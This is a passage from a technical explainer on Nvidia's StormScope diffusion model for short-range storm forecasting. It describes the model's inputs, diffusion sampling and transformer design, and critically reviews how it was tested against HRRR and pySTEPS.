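cos θ = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos h.

Here φ is the latitude of the cell, δ is the latitude at which the sun is overhead that day, and h is the time from local solar noon, counted as 15° per hour. The cosine is 1 when the sun is overhead and 0 when it is on the horizon. Without this input, the network could easily mistake nightfall for dissolving cloud, since both darken the visible channels. The coordinates may also help, because the January version has no map of terrain height but can learn from them that storms often form over the Rockies on summer afternoons.

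### Training data

Pathak and colleagues trained the satellite branch on GOES images from 2018 to 2023 and the radar branch on MRMS maps from 2020 to 2023, and kept 2024 for testing. They converted all the data to a grid of 512 by 896 cells, derived from HRRR's, and used one image every 10 minutes. This discards much detail, because each StormScope cell covers the area of 36 MRMS cells and four out of five radar maps go unused.

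If none are missing, six years at this interval come to about 315,000 satellite images, and four years to about 210,000 radar maps. They contain far fewer independent examples of weather, because two maps 10 minutes apart are nearly the same. The radar branch was trained on only four spring storm seasons, so its training data may contain no examples of a rare kind of outbreak.

All the training images came from one satellite, GOES-16. GOES-19, which carries an imager of the same design, took over its position in April 2025, so a forecast made today starts from a different instrument. The January tests used data from 2024, before the switch, so they did not show whether it affects accuracy.

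### Nowcasting and nearcasting

The 10-minute and hourly variants belong to two modes, which Pathak and colleagues call nowcasting and nearcasting. The product name Earth-2 Nowcasting covers both.

| | Nowcasting | Nearcasting |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 0 to 2 hours | 0 to 12 hours |
| Step | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Past images used | Six, from the preceding hour | One, the latest |
| Global model field, satellite branch | None | Height of the 500 hPa level |
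| Global model field, radar branch | None | Simulated radar reflectivity |
| New forecasts | Every few minutes | Less often, depending on the global model |

In nowcasting mode, StormScope uses only observations. Six consecutive images show how fast a storm is moving and whether it is growing. A new forecast can start as soon as new images arrive.

In nearcasting mode, the network receives only one image, which shows a storm's position but not its motion. Over 12 hours, the large-scale weather also changes and new systems enter the map. Each branch therefore receives one field from the Global Forecast System (GFS), NOAA's global numerical model. GFS data have a grid spacing of 0.25°, or about 28 km from north to south, which is far too coarse to resolve individual storms.

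The satellite branch receives the height at which the air pressure is 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km above sea level. This one field contains a good estimate of the wind that steers storms, because at that height the wind blows nearly parallel to lines of equal height, at a speed of about

V = (g / f) · |∇Z|.

Z is the height of the 500 hPa level, ∇Z is its slope, g is gravitational acceleration, and f accounts for the Earth's rotation and depends on latitude. At 40° N, a slope of 60 m over 500 km gives a wind speed of about 13 metres per second, or 45 km an hour. Pathak and colleagues took this field from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, to train the model, and from GFS forecasts to run it. The training fields were more accurate than the forecasts, though forecast errors in such large patterns are usually small within 12 hours.

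The radar branch receives the radar echoes that GFS predicts. Pathak and colleagues added them to give the network a physics-based indication of where new storms will form. They gave each branch only one GFS field to limit how much GFS's errors affect the forecast and to avoid making StormScope too dependent on when GFS forecasts arrive. They point out that an AI model of global weather could supply the fields instead.

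The published hourly radar model seems to differ from this description. Its documentation lists only the eight satellite channels as additional inputs, and in Nvidia's worked example only the satellite branch uses GFS data. When Pathak and colleagues tested the radar branch with and without the GFS echoes, the version without them had a lower FSS at 20 dBZ at every lead time, and the gap was larger at longer lead times. The downloadable model may therefore be somewhat less accurate than the full nearcasting version in the paper.

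Nowcasting ends at two hours, so the advertised range of zero to six hours depends on nearcasting. For a forecast four hours ahead, StormScope needs data from a global numerical weather model, but not from a storm-scale model such as HRRR. Nearcasting also produces only one map an hour, so a storm cell that lasts 40 minutes may appear on a single map, or form and dissipate between two.

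## How the model generates a forecast

In nowcasting mode, StormScope starts from the last six satellite and radar images and generates the images for ten minutes later. It adds these to its input and repeats the step until the forecast extends two hours ahead. Each step uses random numbers, so two runs from the same observations give different forecasts. Each forecast should look like something the satellite and radars could have recorded.

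### Averages and samples

A network that always gives the same output for the same input cannot do this. Training it to minimise squared error makes it predict the average of the possible outcomes, as in the earlier example of the two towns.

Averaging distorts radar maps even more than rain rates, because reflectivity is logarithmic. Suppose a cell has an even chance of 50 dBZ, about 49 mm of rain an hour, or 0 dBZ, which is practically dry. The two rain rates average about 24 mm an hour. The two reflectivities average 25 dBZ, or 1.3 mm an hour, so the network would forecast drizzle where there will be either very heavy rain or almost none.

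Such blurred predictions are averages. An average is a reasonable estimate of how much rain to expect, but it cannot show a forecaster whether a line of storms will hold together. *Advancing Realistic Precipitation Nowcasting with a Spatiotemporal Transformer-Based Denoising Diffusion Model*, a paper on another diffusion model for rain, goes too far in saying that these predictions have "no reference value".

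StormScope instead draws samples from a probability distribution, p(x₊ | x₋, c), where x₊ is the next image, x₋ is the six images from the past hour, and c is the other inputs, such as location and the sun's angle. In the example, half of the samples would have 50 dBZ in the cell, half would have 0 dBZ, and none would have 25 dBZ. The model draws all cells of the map together, so a storm that misses one town can hit the neighbouring town in the same sample.

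Nobody can write this distribution down, because a map has 458,752 cells and the archive contains only the one outcome that occurred for each past hour.

### Training the denoiser

Diffusion models get round this with an exercise that needs only one outcome at a time. StormScope uses the version that Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) set out in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. The training program picks a moment from the archive, takes the six images up to that moment and the one that followed, and adds random noise to the last. The network, which acts as a denoiser, receives the noisy image together with the six clean ones and has to recover the image under the noise. The program then adjusts the network to reduce

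L(θ) = E[ λ(σ) · ‖D_θ(x₊ + n; x₋, c, σ) − x₊‖² ].

D_θ is the denoiser, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The noise n is a separate random number for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The double bars and the square stand for the sum of squared errors over all cells, and λ(σ) is a weight. E is the average over moments in the archive, noise levels and noise patterns. Pathak and colleagues exclude cells without data, such as those beyond radar range, from the sum.

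The noise level σ varies between training examples. The program first rescales the images so that their values typically differ from the average by about 1. On that scale, a storm is still clearly visible at a noise level of 0.1, while a noise level of 100 hides the whole map. The denoiser makes much smaller errors when there is little noise to remove, so the weight λ is larger at low noise levels to compensate. With Karras and colleagues' settings, λ is about 100 at σ = 0.1 and about 4 at σ = 10.

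The denoiser also combines the noisy image with the network's output, so the network does not have to redraw the whole image when it is nearly clean. In the same settings, the noisy image has a weight of 99 per cent at σ = 0.05, and the network supplies only a small correction. At σ = 5 the weight is 1 per cent, and the network has to produce nearly everything.

### From noise to a map in 100 steps

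To make a forecast, StormScope begins with pure noise and applies the denoiser repeatedly, lowering the noise level a little each time. If x is the current noisy image, σ its noise level and σ′ the next lower level, the basic step is

x_new = (σ′/σ) · x + (1 − σ′/σ) · D(x; σ).

For instance, when the noise level falls from 10 to 9, the new image is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the denoiser's estimate.

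The denoiser also learned by minimising a squared error, so each of its estimates is an average over all the images that could match the noisy input. Karras and colleagues show that with very strong noise, this estimate approaches the average of the whole training set. StormScope's denoiser also receives the past hour, so its first estimate is close to the average of all possible continuations, the same blurred image a plain network would have predicted. As the noise falls, the average covers fewer and fewer continuations, until only one is left and the blur is gone.

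Karras and colleagues illustrate the process with data that can take only two values, +1 and −1. Let +1 mean that a storm hits one town and −1 that it hits the other, with equal chances. The ideal denoiser is then D(x; σ) = tanh(x/σ²), where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1. A run that has the value 8 at a noise level of 10 continues as follows:

| Noise level σ | Noisy value x | Denoiser's estimate |
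|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.00 |

The first estimate is close to zero, halfway between the towns, and the last estimate is over the first town. A run that starts from −8 ends at the second town. The starting noise is equally likely to be negative or positive, so half of all runs end at each town. If the storm had a 75% chance of hitting the first town, and the network had learned the odds correctly, three quarters of the runs would end there.

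StormScope takes 100 such steps for each new image. The steps get smaller as the noise falls, because Karras and colleagues found that errors near the end of the process do the most harm. In their method, every step except the last runs the network a second time, at the new noise level, to correct the first calculation. That makes 199 runs per image.

Before each step, the sampler also adds some new noise, which it then removes along with the old. Karras and colleagues call this churn. The default setting in Nvidia's software raises the noise level by 10 per cent each time. Churn lets later steps correct errors made in earlier ones, but too much gradually removes detail. The right amount seems to depend on trial and error. Any churn made Karras and colleagues' best model worse on a set of small, simple pictures, but churn helped on a more varied set.

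### Separate networks for layout and detail

The large features of a map form before the details because averaging noise over N cells reduces it by a factor of √N. At σ = 10, the noise in a single cell is ten times as strong as the signal. A sheet of cloud 600 km across covers about 10,000 cells, so the noise averaged over it is only a tenth as strong as the signal. The denoiser can therefore place the cloud sheet while noise still hides a storm that fills three cells.

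The January version has separate networks, or experts, for arranging cloud sheets at high noise levels and drawing storm cores at low ones. The November version has three experts. The idea comes from image generation. Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022), in *eDiff-I*, studied a model that turns a written description into a picture. When they replaced the description for the last 7 per cent of the denoising, the picture did not visibly change. The description had determined the layout early on, and the late steps only added detail based on what was already in the picture.

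Balaji and colleagues trained several networks, each for different noise levels. Making one network larger would have slowed every step. Only one of the networks runs at each step, so sampling takes no more computation than with a single network of the same size, but the computer has to store all of them.

The comparison with weather maps is inexact because the latest radar map, unlike a written description, contains fine detail. It shows the position of every storm core, so it probably remains useful to the low-noise expert until the last step.

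It also makes the high-noise expert's task rather easy. In the November paper, Pathak and colleagues note that the large-scale pattern hardly changes in ten minutes, and report that this expert showed signs of overfitting, or memorising its training examples, when they trained it for longer. *Climate in a Bottle* (Brenowitz, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in an Nvidia model that generates global weather maps for a given date and sea temperature. After long training, a single network produced large-scale pressure patterns that followed the historical record implausibly closely. The team solved this by using experts and limiting the training at high noise. With two networks, developers can stop training the high-noise expert when it begins to memorise cloud sheets and continue training the other on storm cores.

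### Patches and neighbourhood attention

Each expert is a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. A transformer works on tokens, which represent pieces of words in a language model and pieces of the map in StormScope. The network divides the map's grid of 512 by 896 cells into patches of 4 by 4 cells, each patch 24 km wide. This gives 128 by 224 patches, or 28,672 in all.

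Nvidia's worked example prints the structure of the hourly radar model. Each cell has 14 values, including the noisy reflectivity, the latest observed reflectivity and the eight satellite channels. The network converts each patch of 16 cells, which holds 224 numbers, into a token, a list of 768 numbers. It then adds a second list of the same length, learned in training, that marks the patch's place on the map. These lists are specific to places in the United States, so users cannot simply apply the trained network to another continent.

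The tokens then pass through 16 blocks, each of which also receives the noise level σ and rescales the tokens accordingly. Within a block, an attention step mixes information from different patches, and a small network then processes each token by itself. For the attention step, the block computes three lists from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The new content of token i is

Σ_j a_ij · v_j, with a_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d).

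The weights a_ij add up to 1, and d is the length of the query and key lists. If training has made the query of a patch in eastern Kansas match the key of a patch to its west with a growing cloud, the Kansas token receives information about that cloud. After the last block, the network turns each token back into 16 reflectivity values, one for each cell. Judging by the layer sizes and the size of the published file, one such network has about 190 million parameters.

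Standard attention takes a lot of computation because it needs a weight for every pair of tokens, which here would mean 28,672² weights, or about 822 million, in every block. StormScope instead uses neighbourhood attention, in which each token draws only on the 31 by 31 window of tokens around it. This takes 28,672 × 961 weights, or about 28 million, about a thirtieth as many.

The window is 31 patches of 24 km, or 744 km, wide and reaches about 360 km in each direction. This is ample for a ten-minute step, in which a storm moving at 60 km an hour covers 10 km and sound covers about 200 km. Information can travel further than one window because each block works on the output of the previous one. At 15 patches per block, 16 blocks can carry it across 240 patches, which is more than the width of the map.

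Neighbourhood attention saves more weights on finer grids. Halving the grid spacing to 3 km gives four times as many patches, so full attention would need 16 times as many weights. Neighbourhood attention with the same number of patches per window would need only four times as many, though each window would span half the distance.

### A two-hour forecast in 12 steps

A forecast that starts at 5 p.m., for example, uses the satellite images and radar maps from every ten minutes between 4:10 and 5:00, inclusive. The satellite branch runs first and generates all eight channels of the satellite image for 5:10. The radar branch then generates the radar map for 5:10 from the six earlier radar maps and the satellite images, including the new one. The program adds the new image and map to the input, drops those from 4:10, and repeats the process for 5:20.

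| Step | Forecast for | Observed radar maps in the input | Generated radar maps in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5:10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 5:20 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 6:00 | 1 | 5 |
| 7 | 6:10 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 7:00 | 0 | 6 |

After the first hour of the forecast, the input no longer contains any observed maps, so the second half is based entirely on generated images. With two branches, 12 steps and 199 runs per image, the whole forecast takes 4,776 network runs.

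The published code for the hourly variant handles the satellite images slightly differently. In Nvidia's worked example, which starts at 12:00 UTC, the satellite branch also runs first, but the radar branch receives the new image only in the following step. It generates the radar map for 13:00 from the real satellite image of 12:00, and the map for 14:00 from the generated image of 13:00. The first radar map therefore depends on observations alone, but the radar branch always uses a satellite image an hour older than the newest one available.

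### How noise produces an ensemble

To produce an ensemble, StormScope repeats the forecast from the same observations with different random noise. In the first step, the members differ only in their noise. In the second, each member's input includes its own forecast image for 5:10, so small differences between members can grow. If one member has a new cell over Wichita at 5:20, its later images may show the cell's outflow triggering more cells, while a member without the cell stays dry. Each member has its own satellite and radar forecasts, which keeps its clouds and rain consistent with each other.

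The ensemble members do not depend on one another, so a processor can compute several at once. In Nvidia's example, the user sets the number with the batch size, as far as the processor's memory allows.

WoFS creates its spread by starting its members from different states of the atmosphere, whereas StormScope's members all start from identical images. StormScope's spread reflects what the network has learned about how differently similar situations can develop. This includes the effects of wind and humidity that the images do not show, because past situations with nearly the same images often developed differently. The random numbers do not represent faults in the current input, such as a misaligned satellite image or a radar that is out of service, so all members would share those faults.

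### How errors feed back

The model is trained only on single steps that start from real images. In a forecast, every step after the first uses generated images, and any flaw in them affects later steps. If each step made storms 1 per cent too weak, they would be 11 per cent too weak after 12 steps and more than 50 per cent too weak after 72, the number a 12-hour forecast would need at 10 minutes per step. Nearcasting covers 12 hours in 12 hourly steps, so errors have fewer steps in which to accumulate, but each step is harder to predict.

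Sampling limits the blur that can build up over successive forecast steps. A plain network would produce a slightly blurred image in its first step and take that image as input for the second. Because it saw only sharp images in training, the blur would probably grow with each step. A diffusion model generates a sharp image each time, so its input still resembles the training data even when the storms are in the wrong place.

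Brenowitz and colleagues write that models that run on their own output can drift and become unstable. Their climate model avoids both problems by generating each map independently of the one before. That works for climate statistics, but a storm forecast has to follow from the present weather. They concede that many step-by-step models stay stable for surprisingly long, and a 12-step forecast is short compared with the thousands of steps in a climate simulation.

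Another weakness of StormScope is that it carries only images from one forecast step to the next, whereas numerical models such as HRRR and WoFS carry wind, temperature and humidity. Once the observed images have left the input, whatever StormScope inferred from them about the moisture beneath a storm is retained only to the extent that the generated images reflect it.

Errors also pass from the satellite branch to the radar branch, but never the other way. If the satellite branch wrongly predicts that a cloud will dissolve, it cannot use the heavy rain beneath that cloud to correct the mistake, because it does not receive the radar map. The radar branch may then have to work from conflicting inputs, with a strong echo on the radar map and a clear sky in the satellite forecast.

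### Forecasts without radar

The one-way arrangement lets the satellite branch run by itself where no radar exists. The radar branch cannot do this because it was trained only on cells with radar data. Nvidia's software marks that branch's output beyond the edge of the MRMS map as invalid.

The satellite model that Nvidia published for the Meteosat region in July 2026 relies on this independence. One of its two versions covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa, including large areas with few or no weather radars, on a grid of 4,672 by 4,160 points. Like the ten-minute American model, it takes six images and generates the next one. Nvidia trained it on images from November 2024 to May 2026 and added inputs such as ground elevation and the satellite's viewing angle at each point. Nvidia set aside only one month, October 2024, for testing, which is too little to show how well the model does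 in every season.

A user in such a region gets a forecast of clouds but not rain. Very cold cloud tops usually mean deep storms, but a storm's icy outer cloud can spread far beyond the rain. To turn the images into rain rates, somebody would have to train another network, for example on data from an orbiting radar, as Google did for Global MetNet.

### Splitting the map between processors

The 3 km satellite model that accompanied the January version has a grid of 1,024 by 1,792 points, or about 1.8 million. According to Pathak and colleagues, training it on even one example at a time takes more memory than the 80 GB of a typical data-centre graphics processor. Training has to keep the intermediate results of every block to work out how to adjust the parameters, which themselves take up less than 1 GB. With tokens of 768 numbers, one set of these results for the whole map takes about 176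 MB at two bytes per number, and each of the 16 blocks produces many such sets.

One remedy is to train on small pieces of the map and join them when generating an image. Brenowitz and colleagues do this to produce global maps with a 5 km grid. Their model first generates a coarse map of the whole world, which keeps the pieces consistent with one another, and then adds detail piece by piece. StormScope has no coarse map, and a network that works on one piece has no information about a storm approaching from outside it. Pathak and colleagues also describe a trade-off between efficiency and the coherence of the joined image.

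Two processors share the map, one handling the northern half and the other the southern. Most calculations involve one patch at a time, so they need no communication between processors. Only attention uses data from across the dividing line, so before each attention step the processors exchange the tokens in a strip on either side of it. The result is the same as if one processor had handled the whole map. Full attention would require the processors to exchange all their tokens, which is another reason to use neighbourhood attention.

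In a test with eight processors working as four pairs, the exchange between processors slowed training to about 87.5 per cent of the speed of conventional training, in which each processor handles complete maps by itself. Pathak and colleagues expect the method to work for larger maps, including maps of the whole side of the Earth visible from a GOES satellite, if each map is divided among more processors.

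## The January tests against HRRR and radar extrapolation

Pathak and colleagues tested both modes of the January version, comparing nearcasting against HRRR on 360 dates in 2024, and nowcasting against the extrapolation library pySTEPS from 250 starting times chosen for heavy precipitation. StormScope scored better than HRRR for about three hours. It also scored better than pySTEPS, but only when the comparison used areas larger than a single grid cell. Both results depend on the scoring method, since the same two forecasts can rank in opposite order under two common scores.

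### Hits, misses and near misses

To score a radar forecast, researchers choose a threshold, such as 40 dBZ, and count every cell at or above it as an event. An event in both the forecast and the observations is a hit. One that appears only in the observations is a miss, and one that appears only in the forecast is a false alarm. Besides the CSI, two simpler ratios are common:

POD = hits / (hits + misses),

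SR = hits / (hits + false alarms).

The probability of detection (POD) is the share of observed events that the model forecast, and the success ratio (SR) is the share of forecast events that occurred. Neither means much alone, because a model that predicts storms everywhere has a perfect POD but a very low SR. Both missed events and false alarms lower the CSI. The frequency bias is POD divided by SR, which equals the number of forecast events per observed event.

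Suppose a map has 21 cells, each 6 km wide, and storms occur in two of them. The forecast puts the first storm in the right cell and the second storm one cell too far east.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | Observed and forecast | – | – | Observed | Forecast | – |
| 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Cell by cell, this forecast has one hit, one miss and one false alarm, so its CSI is 1/3. The second storm counts as two errors, a miss in the cell it hit and a false alarm in the cell where the forecast put it. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast that left out the second storm would have one hit and one miss, so its CSI would be 1/2. It would score higher, although people in cell E would surely prefer a warning 6 km off to no warning.

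The Fractions Skill Score (FSS) reduces the problem by comparing neighbourhoods:

FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²).

For each cell, f is the fraction of the surrounding square in which the forecast has an event, and o is the same fraction in the observations. The sums run over all cells. A forecast scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if no square contains both forecast and observed events.

With squares of 3 by 3 cells, each storm on the map gives nine cells a fraction of 1/9. The forecast and observed fractions differ in only six cells, in columns D and G, and each of these adds (1/9)² to the upper sum. The two lower sums contain 18 such terms each, so the FSS is 1 − 6/36, or 0.83.

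| Forecast | POD | SR | CSI | FSS, single cells | FSS, 3 × 3 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second storm one cell off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Second storm left out | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The FSS has the same fault as the CSI when computed on single cells, but with the larger squares it ranks the misplaced forecast above the incomplete one. Researchers can also widen the CSI by counting an event in a cell if one occurs anywhere in the square around it. The misplaced forecast then has a CSI of 0.71, while the incomplete one stays at 0.50.

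An FSS value is hard to interpret without the threshold and the neighbourhood size, because a forecast can have larger errors and still score well when the neighbourhood is wider. In many situations the score is also higher for forecasts that are too smooth or that predict an event too often. There is no agreed score at which a forecast becomes useful. A common rule sets it at 0.5 for events that cover little of the map, while the developers of StormCast and HRRRCast used 0.4. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (2023) proposes a more robust way to decide whether the skill is high enough.

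### Scores for ensembles

An ensemble gives a range of outcomes, which a count of hits and misses cannot assess. The Continuous Ranked Probability Score (CRPS) compares the whole range with the one outcome that occurred. For M members with values x₁ to x_M and an observed value y, it is

CRPS = (1/M) · Σ_i |x_i − y| − (1/(2M²)) · Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|.

The first term is the average error of the members. The second is half the average difference between them, which gives credit for spread. Lower values are better. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its error.

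In the earlier example, a downpour of 40 mm an hour will hit one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of 20 mm an hour in both towns is off by 20 in each. A forecast that picks one town is off by either 0 or 40, which also averages 20. An ensemble with half its members over each town has an average error of 20 too, but CRPS subtracts half the average difference between members, which is also 20. Because the ensemble represents the uncertainty correctly, its CRPS is 20 − 10 = 10 whichever town the storm hits, half the average score of either single forecast.

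The CRPS of a national radar map depends mostly on places with little or no rain, because storms cover so little of the map. *A Diffusion-Based Framework for High-Resolution Precipitation Forecasting over CONUS* (Vicens-Miquel, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) excluded areas with too little rain from its training set, and about three quarters of the remaining points were still dry.

In the ensemble version of the FSS, f is the average of the members' fractions. If half of the members have a storm in one cell of a 3 by 3 square and the others have none in the square, f is 1/18.

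A reliability diagram shows whether forecast probabilities match what happens. Researchers count how often a storm occurred when the ensemble gave it a chance of about 70 per cent, for example. They repeat this for other probabilities and plot the observed frequencies against the forecast probabilities. If the forecasts are reliable, the points lie on the diagonal. If storms occurred in only half of the 70 per cent cases, that point lies below the diagonal, and the forecast was overconfident. A reliable forecast is not necessarily useful, since a model that gave the long-term average chance of a storm every day would be perfectly reliable.

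### Nearcasting against HRRR

For the comparison with HRRR, Pathak and colleagues chose 360 dates spaced evenly over a full year and varied the forecasts' start time. Each time, they compared one StormScope forecast with one HRRR run, using the FSS at thresholds of 20 and 30 dBZ. This was fairer than the main tests of StormCast and HRRRCast, which compared several runs of the network with one HRRR run.

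StormScope led for about three hours and remained competitive for about five. Spin-up and gaps in data assimilation harm HRRR's forecasts most during these hours, while StormScope starts from the observed echoes. Later, the echoes' exact starting positions matter less, and HRRR benefits from computing the wind and moisture that produce the next storms.

The paper's summaries variously give the length of StormScope's advantage as three, four or six hours. *Storm-scale forecasting from observations*, a March conference abstract by Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026), claims "leading performance" from one to six hours. The FSS curves support the three-hour figure. The longer figures are defensible only if "leading" includes hours in which StormScope was merely close to HRRR.

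In the paper's supplement, Pathak and colleagues paired each StormScope forecast with the corresponding HRRR forecast and tested whether the average difference in FSS could be due to chance. The difference was statistically significant at every lead time in one comparison, and at every lead time except four hours in the other. A significant difference can favour either model, so these results could easily be misread as showing that StormScope stayed ahead for longer than it did. The exception at four hours is probably where the two curves cross, with StormScope ahead before it and HRRR ahead after it.

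A statistically significant difference can also be small. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 360 pairs would have a standard error of 0.1/√360, or about 0.005. A gap of just over 0.01 in FSS would then be significant, though too small for any forecaster to notice.

The choice of thresholds limits the result more than the statistics do. The January comparison with HRRR included scores at 20 and 30 dBZ, which indicate light rain, but not at 40 dBZ, the usual threshold for a storm. The result is also limited because the test dates were spread evenly over the year, so the average combines easier and harder seasons. Vicens-Miquel and colleagues found that both HRRR and their own networks did best from November to April and much worse from May to September, because widespread winter rain is easier to predict than summer storms.

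HRRR is also known to predict too many events at these thresholds. Abdi and colleagues measured its frequency bias, the ratio of forecast to observed events, at about 1.2 to 2.7, with the larger values for weaker echoes. At a bias of 2, half of the forecast events must be false alarms even if the model catches every real one, so the SR cannot exceed 0.5. Some of StormScope's lead may therefore come from predicting a more realistic area of light rain instead of placing the rain better. One way to separate the two is to compare, say, the wettest 5 per cent of the forecast map with the wettest 5 per cent of the observed one. Both maps then have the same number of events, so only their positions affect the score.

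The comparison favours HRRR in one respect, because it pairs forecasts by starting time and does not count the wait of about an hour for HRRR's data. At 6 p.m., a forecaster would be choosing between a new StormScope forecast and an HRRR run from 5 p.m. or earlier.

### Five members against five HRRR runs

HRRR has no ensemble of its own, so Pathak and colleagues assembled one from successive runs. This time-lagged ensemble combines forecasts for the same moment from runs that started at different times. For 9 p.m., it might use the runs from 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 p.m. The method requires no extra computation, and NOAA has used it in an experimental HRRR product. The team used CRPS to compare five of these runs with five StormScope members.

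Time-lagged runs are a weak substitute for a real ensemble. In the example, only the 8 p.m. run is a one-hour forecast, and the others are two to five hours old. The runs differ because of their ages as well as the uncertainty of the weather. This puts HRRR at the greatest disadvantage at short lead times, where StormScope did best, so StormScope's CRPS advantage over HRRR is weaker evidence than the FSS comparison between single forecasts.

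Real physics-based ensembles already existed. In 2021, Espeholt and colleagues had compared MetNet-2 with one of them, the High Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF), and found that their network predicted accumulated rain better up to 12 hours ahead. Another reason WoFS would have been a harder test than lagged HRRR runs is that research cited by Abdi and colleagues found its main advantage in its probabilities. Pathak and colleagues did not make the comparison with WoFS until November.

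StormScope's probabilities were overconfident in January because its ensemble members were too similar. One likely cause is that they all start from the same images, so their spread doesn't account for errors in the observations. StormCast had the same weakness.

The supplement gives a CRPS for a larger ensemble of 24 members over 12 hours, in millimetres of rain an hour. To convert reflectivity into rain, Pathak and colleagues used Z = 300 · R^1.4. They call this the Marshall-Palmer relation, but that relation is Z = 200 · R^1.6. The two formulas almost agree at 40 dBZ, but at 50 dBZ theirs gives about 63 mm an hour and Marshall-Palmer gives about 49, so errors in storm cores weigh more in their score.

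### The contribution of the global model

Nearcasting uses GFS data, so its lead over HRRR does not come from observations alone. When Pathak and colleagues ran the same 360 starts without the GFS echoes, the radar branch had a lower FSS at 20 dBZ in 18 km neighbourhoods from the first hour on.

By contrast, Abdi and colleagues had found that global data offered HRRRCast little benefit in the first six hours and may even have done harm. The difference could come from the networks' inputs. HRRRCast starts with HRRR's full three-dimensional wind, temperature and humidity, to which a coarse global model can add little at first. StormScope starts with images, so even rough information from GFS about where conditions favor rain may add something new.

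HRRR also depends on GFS, so StormScope's use of GFS does not make the comparison unfair. GFS drives an intermediate regional model, the Rapid Refresh, which drives HRRR. A practical problem is that GFS takes hours to compute and distribute. Pathak and colleagues suggest giving StormScope a slightly older GFS forecast, which would be ready when the latest radar image arrives. They expect this could work for the steering winds and fronts, which change slowly, but they left the trade-off between more global data and faster delivery for later work.

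### The infrared test

Pathak and colleagues also tested forecasts of infrared images, in which storms appear as cloud tops colder than 235 K. This tests the satellite branch, which has to work alone where there is no radar. The test is directly relevant to the hope, stated in the conference abstract, of bringing storm forecasts to oceans and to countries without a strong weather model of their own.

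Good infrared scores do not guarantee good rain forecasts. A storm's icy top spreads beyond the area of rain and can persist after the updraft below has collapsed, so it changes more slowly than a strong radar echo and is easier to predict. The test also took place over the United States, and the January version had no training examples from tropical oceans, where storms develop in different surroundings.

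### Nowcasting against pySTEPS

Only the nowcasting test covered storm-strength radar echoes. Pathak and colleagues chose 250 starting times with heavy precipitation and compared StormScope with pySTEPS at 40 dBZ over the following two hours. The forecasts had little skill at the scale of single 6 km cells, but StormScope did better than pySTEPS over larger neighbourhoods.

The poor result on single cells is unsurprising because a storm moving at 60 km an hour crosses a 6 km cell in six minutes. A forecast that gets the path exactly right but runs six minutes late puts the storm's core in the wrong cell and incurs the double penalty. StormScope's lead when scored over larger neighbourhoods means that it was better at predicting how much of a district the storms would cover, but not that it could predict which town they would hit.

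The team chose times with heavy precipitation so that there would be enough strong echoes to score. This sample can't be used to measure how often a model predicts storms on days when none occur. A warning service would need to know this because most days are quiet, and forecasters would soon ignore a model that frequently gave false alarms.

Extrapolation is also a weak baseline in heavy rain. *Hybrid physics-AI outperforms numerical weather prediction for extreme precipitation nowcasting* (Das, Posch and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 damaging rain events in the Tennessee Valley. The median correlation between the pySTEPS forecasts and the observed rain was zero even at one hour, and HRRR did no better. DGMR and NowcastNet had both beaten pySTEPS years earlier, so StormScope's win did not establish whether it was better than either of them, and the January paper did not compare it with them.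 Such a comparison takes some care, because those networks forecast rain rates on a much finer grid while StormScope forecasts reflectivity, but the November paper made one with NowcastNet.

The 6 km grid limited both January tests. They ignored detail that HRRR can represent on its own 3 km grid, and StormScope had only a few cells in which to draw a storm. The grid may also have harmed StormScope's training. HRRRCast's developers made their first 6 km data by keeping every other point of the HRRR grid in each direction. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* reports that this caused aliasing, in which detail too fine for the new grid reappears as false patterns at larger scales. The gain from training HRRRCast on the full 3 km grid persisted in larger neighbourhoods, where the grid might be expected to matter less. The effect on StormScope could differ in size because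 its images come from radar and satellites rather than from HRRR.

### Was StormScope the first to beat a physics-based model?

Nvidia announced Earth-2 Nowcasting as the first model to outperform physics-based ones at short-term precipitation forecasting "by simulating storm dynamics directly". The claim would be false without the quoted qualifier. Sønderby and colleagues reported in 2020 that MetNet beat HRRR for up to eight hours, and said that to their knowledge it was the first machine-learning model to do so at such a scale and range. MetNet-2 later beat both HRRR and HREF.

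The qualification excludes the MetNet models, which give a probability for each place and never generate a moving storm, but not NowcastNet, which generates complete sequences of maps. Das and colleagues compared NowcastNet with HRRR on a common 3 km grid for their 30 events. For rain above 16 mm an hour, NowcastNet had a median CSI of 0.30 and HRRR 0.04. NowcastNet also had better median scores for detecting rain at one, two and three hours, although both models were close to useless for the heaviest rain at the longer lead times.

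This evidence is limited because the events came from one region and Das and colleagues chose them for the damage they caused. The study also began from a known failure of HRRR. It followed a flood at Waverly, Tennessee, in August 2021, when a gauge recorded 17 inches (430 mm) of rain in a day and HRRR had predicted 4 inches. NowcastNet predicted too much rain overall, and its errors in rain amount were larger than HRRR's at two and three hours. Still, Nvidia claims to be the first to outperform a physics-based model, and NowcastNet had done so on heavy rain more than a year earlier. The January comparison with HRRR did not cover heavy rain.

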